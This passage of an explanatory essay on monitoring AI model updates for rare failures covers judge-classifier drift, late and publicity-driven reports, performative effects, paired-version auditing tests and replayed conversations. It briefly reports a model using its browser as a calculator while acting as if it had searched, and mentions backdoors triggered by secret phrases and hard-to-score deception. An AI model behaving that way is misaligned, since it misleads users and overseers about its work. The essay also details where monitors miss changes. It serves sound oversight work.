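The comcastcares record also had many more positive labels than a record of rare harms would, with about 26 in the training period and 58 in the test period. With the study's settings, each positive label adds slightly less than one point to the Page–Hinkley score and the alarm limit is eight, so an alarm requires at least nine positives, and the seven flags in the running example could never trigger one. The two-proportion test relies on a bell-curve approximation, which is unreliable here because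 a block of about 138 labels contains only 1.4 positives on average at the old rate.

The study counted an old answer as fitting a new question if the company had sent nearly identical replies to the old question and the new one, and nobody judged the fit directly. If comcastcares began to use more standard replies, which the authors consider plausible, the label rate would rise even if customers asked the same questions as before. A service outage could also raise the rate by producing a burst of near-identical exchanges, and both tests would treat each exchange as independent evidence.

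### When the flagging changes

Operators of language models face the same difficulty when an automatic classifier sets the flags. Suppose the classifier used to flag 1 output in 10,000, and half of those flags were mistakes. If an update to the classifier raises the mistaken flags from 0.5 to 4.5 in 10,000, the flag rate rises from 1 to 5 in 10,000 with no change in the model. The classifier would still pass 99.955% of clean outputs, down from 99.995%, and few accuracy tests would reveal the difference.

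Many operators now use a second language model as the classifier, or "judge", and small changes to the judge can greatly affect its results. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, cite an audit of three commercial systems that write doctors' notes. When the auditors changed only the judge's instruction, the share of suspected errors that it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A judge that runs on another company's servers can also change without notice.

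*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell the two kinds of change apart. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of outputs, the anchors. The current judge then scores randomly chosen anchors at regular intervals alongside the live outputs. Since the anchors never change, a shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels can come only from the judge. One e-value monitor tracks this gap and another tracks the live scores. If the anchor monitor signals before the live monitor, or within a set number of outputs after it, the operator attributes the change to the judge.

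Li tried this method on two real changes. When a newer Gemini model replaced the judge, the method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, which also disturbed the live monitor, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 on a second dataset. Li also tested what he describes as standard industry practice, a large-sample test on a moving window that the operator repeats after every observation. It gave a false alarm on 75% of streams with no change. A Page–Hinkley test with a properly calibrated limit avoided this high false alarm rate, but it detected one real change to a more lenient judge only 8% of the time.

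These results concern average quality scores between 0 and 1, and Li's live monitor ignores any fall of less than 0.05. It would therefore miss a rise in rare harms from 1 to 5 in 10,000, which moves an average by only 0.0004. Small changes are also hard to detect with anchors. In the example above, an operator would need about 10,000 clean anchors to see the judge's mistakes go from 0.5 to 4.5. Borderline cases would probably reveal a change in the judge much sooner, but would not show how much the live flag rate had moved.

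For rare failures, it is simpler to store the old outputs and run the current classifier on all of them before any comparison, so that the same classifier labels both sides of Fisher's table. At about $0.0016 per call, the price Li gives for a strong judge, labeling 20,000 outputs would cost roughly $31. Privacy rules may prevent an operator from keeping old outputs, and an unchanged classifier can still mislabel outputs from a new version that writes in a different style.

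People therefore still need to audit the classifier. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly check a random sample of unflagged outputs without knowing the classifier's verdict. They also propose a risk-adjusted CUSUM on how often the reviewers disagree with the classifier. Overall agreement is misleading when failures are rare. In their hypothetical example, a judge agrees with clinicians on 90 of 100 notes but misses all five unsafe ones. An audit of a few hundred outputs can expose a badly broken classifier but not a slight loss of sensitivity. If reviewers check 300 unflagged outputs and find no failures, as many as 1 in 100 unflagged outputs could still be failures, which is a hundred times the flag rate in the running example.

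### Late reports, publicity and missing exposure

Flags that depend on users' complaints can also arrive late. Suppose the new version caused five failures in its first month, but only two of the complaints arrived before the month ended. A comparison on the last day would count two failures for the new version and two for the old, giving a p-value of 0.41, and would miss the rise. The operator can correct for this by dating each failure to the output that caused it and counting, for both versions, only complaints that arrived within, for example, 30 days of the output. This makes the comparison fair but delays it by a month.

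Publicity has the opposite effect. If a news story raises the share of failures that users report from one in ten to one in two, complaints rise fivefold while the failure rate stays the same. Adjusting dates can't fix this, because the reporting rate is also unknown. An operator needs a random sample of outputs that reviewers check whether or not anyone complains, and should keep flags from that sample separate from the complaints.

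Exposure is the easiest item to record, but it is often missing. Compared with a baseline of 2 flags in 20,000 checked outputs, 5 flags in 10,000 are evidence of a rise, but 5 in 50,000 are not, because the rate is the same. In the California data, Waymo had 224 disengagements and Zoox had 58, but Zoox's rate per mile was seven times Waymo's. Pan and colleagues conclude that collections of AI incident reports, which rarely include exposure, can help classify the causes of failures but cannot provide rates. For AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, they suggest measuring exposure in hours of work or tool calls.

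### When using the model changes the outcome

A monitor can also go wrong because people act on a model's predictions. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital system that predicts which patients will develop septic shock. When it warns of high risk, doctors are more likely to give antibiotics, which may prevent the shock and make a correct warning look like a mistake.

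The same thing can happen with a language model whose riskiest sessions go to human reviewers. Suppose 10 sessions in 10,000 would end in harm without review, and reviewers catch nine of them, so the recorded rate is 1 in 10,000. If the reviewers become busy or lose trust in the warnings and catch only five, the recorded rate rises to 5 in 10,000 even though the model hasn't changed.

Untreated patients mostly have low predicted risk, and the selection shifts as doctors' trust in the system changes. Feng and colleagues therefore monitor calibration among the untreated, comparing each predicted risk with the share of untreated patients at that risk who had the outcome. They prove that this is valid if, among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. It is also valid if the untreated patients differ from the rest,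 as long as the difference at each level of risk stays constant over time.

The paper's monitor is a CUSUM with dynamic limits. These address two of the objections to the basic chart by allowing for changes in the mix of untreated patients and for uncertainty about the pre-change parameters. But the monitor starts from an initial period that the operator assumes to be free of changes, and its theoretical results hold in the limit as that period grows longer. An operator cannot confirm either of the method's two conditions from the monitoring data alone, because nobody observes what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment. Reviewers who read a session before deciding whether to step in will probably violate the first condition, because they see more than the risk score.

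### Running both versions on the same prompts

An operator can avoid most of these problems, and the unknown baseline, by giving the old and new versions the same prompts and scoring both sets of answers with the same classifier. Both versions then have the same mix of requests and the same exposure, and the operator doesn't have to wait for complaints.

Only the prompts on which exactly one version fails carry information. If the versions are equally likely to fail, the failure on each such prompt is equally likely to come from either one, like a fair coin toss. Suppose that, out of 10,000 prompts, five fail only on the new version and one fails only on the old. The p-value is the chance of at least five heads in six tosses, or 0.11. So the design does not reduce the number of failures needed for an alarm, but it lets the operator run 100,000 prompts in a day instead of waiting for traffic,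 as long as the classifier can score the answers. Prompts should come from different users, because failures on fifty variants of one jailbreak would be clustered again.

The design also shows regressions that an average can hide. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies "negative flips", prompts that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. A new version can have many of these and still score better overall.

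Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, turned the design into an early anytime-valid test for language models. Both versions answer each prompt, and a scoring function rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier batches, learns to tell the two versions' scores apart. With scores b for the old version and b′ for the new one, the evidence is multiplied by

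(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

where ε is the amount of change that the operator is willing to tolerate. With ε = 0 and no change, this factor averages 1, so the running product is an e-value and the usual alarm threshold of 20 applies.

Richter and colleagues took safety-trained versions of three open models, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, and removed the safety training in stages, saving ten checkpoints of each. For Llama 3, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. In another experiment, they trained Llama 3 on unrelated tasks, and its answers became more toxic. The most toxic version had been trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, and was more toxic than the version deliberately trained to refuse less.

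For translation, they compared Llama 3 with Aya-23, a multilingual model, and set the tolerance to the change that a better prompt would cause. The test found a difference in nearly all 32 runs after 100 prompts. Aya-23 was the better translator, so the test had detected an improvement. The test responds to any change in the scores, so the operator has to check the direction of the change.

These sample sizes do not apply to rare failures. Toxicity and translation scores shift on a large share of prompts, but at 5 failures in 10,000, a run of 2,000 prompts contains one failure on average. Richter and colleagues also restrict φ to values between −0.5 and 0.5, so one prompt can at most double the evidence. With yes-or-no flags, an alarm therefore requires at least five prompts on which only one version fails, the same minimum as Fisher's test with equal exposure. Richter and colleagues acknowledge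 that the test may miss very isolated changes, such as a backdoor triggered only by a secret phrase, and that some serious behaviors, including deception, have no good scoring function.

### From test prompts to replayed conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI have since brought the comparison closer to real use by taking conversations from the current release, cutting each one off after a user's message, and having the candidate model write the next reply. For GPT-5.4, they used these replies to forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehavior would occur in real use. They finalized the forecasts before looking at the actual rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

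For types of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half across the releases studied, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The replays were less accurate at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same was about as accurate overall, partly because many of the rates had barely changed.

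The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the test environment and the live product, not from changes in what users asked. This is a strong reason to run both versions in the same test environment, because an operator who compared the new version's replays with the old version's live record could mistake a difference between environments for a change in the model.

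A customer who rents a model may also lose access to the old version without notice, so they have to store that version's answers to a fixed set of prompts in advance. Customers without conversations of their own can use public ones, but the estimates are less accurate. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations.

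Each replay stops after a single reply, so it cannot show a user pushing back, giving up or following dangerous advice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that old records contain only the work that people chose to submit and the system accepted, and that a different model can change what they submit. People may give a more capable version riskier tasks that no old conversation contains. Agents are especially hard to replay because their actions depend on files and services that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate those files and services, and an automatic judge could then hardly tell simulated coding sessions from real ones, but that does not show what a harmful action would have done in the real world. Replays also miss very rare harms, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one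 million.

### Comparing versions in live use

An operator has to run both versions in live use to observe users' reactions. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes two common arrangements. In a shadow deployment, the new version answers live requests but users never see its answers, so the operator can't observe their reactions to it, just as in a replay. In a canary release, a small share of users get the new version.

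A canary release can make Fisher's test exact again. The operator randomly assigns a fixed number of users to each version, then counts the users in each group who had at least one failure. If the version makes no difference, the same users would have had failures on either version, and only the random assignment determined which group they were counted in. The p-value is then exact for a single planned comparison, even if the failure rate drifts, users differ widely or a jailbreak spreads among them. This requires the operator to check both groups' outputs in the same way.

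Failures accumulate slowly in this comparison. If 5% of traffic goes to the new version and the operator spreads 10,000 monthly checks evenly over all traffic, the new version gets 500 checks. At 5 failures per 10,000 outputs, that produces one flag every four months on average. Checking 5,000 outputs from each version would raise this to 2.5 a month, if the new version handles that many requests. The result also describes only the traffic during the comparison. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that requests keep shifting even in that period, and that researchers have given this problem little formal treatment for releases of AI models.
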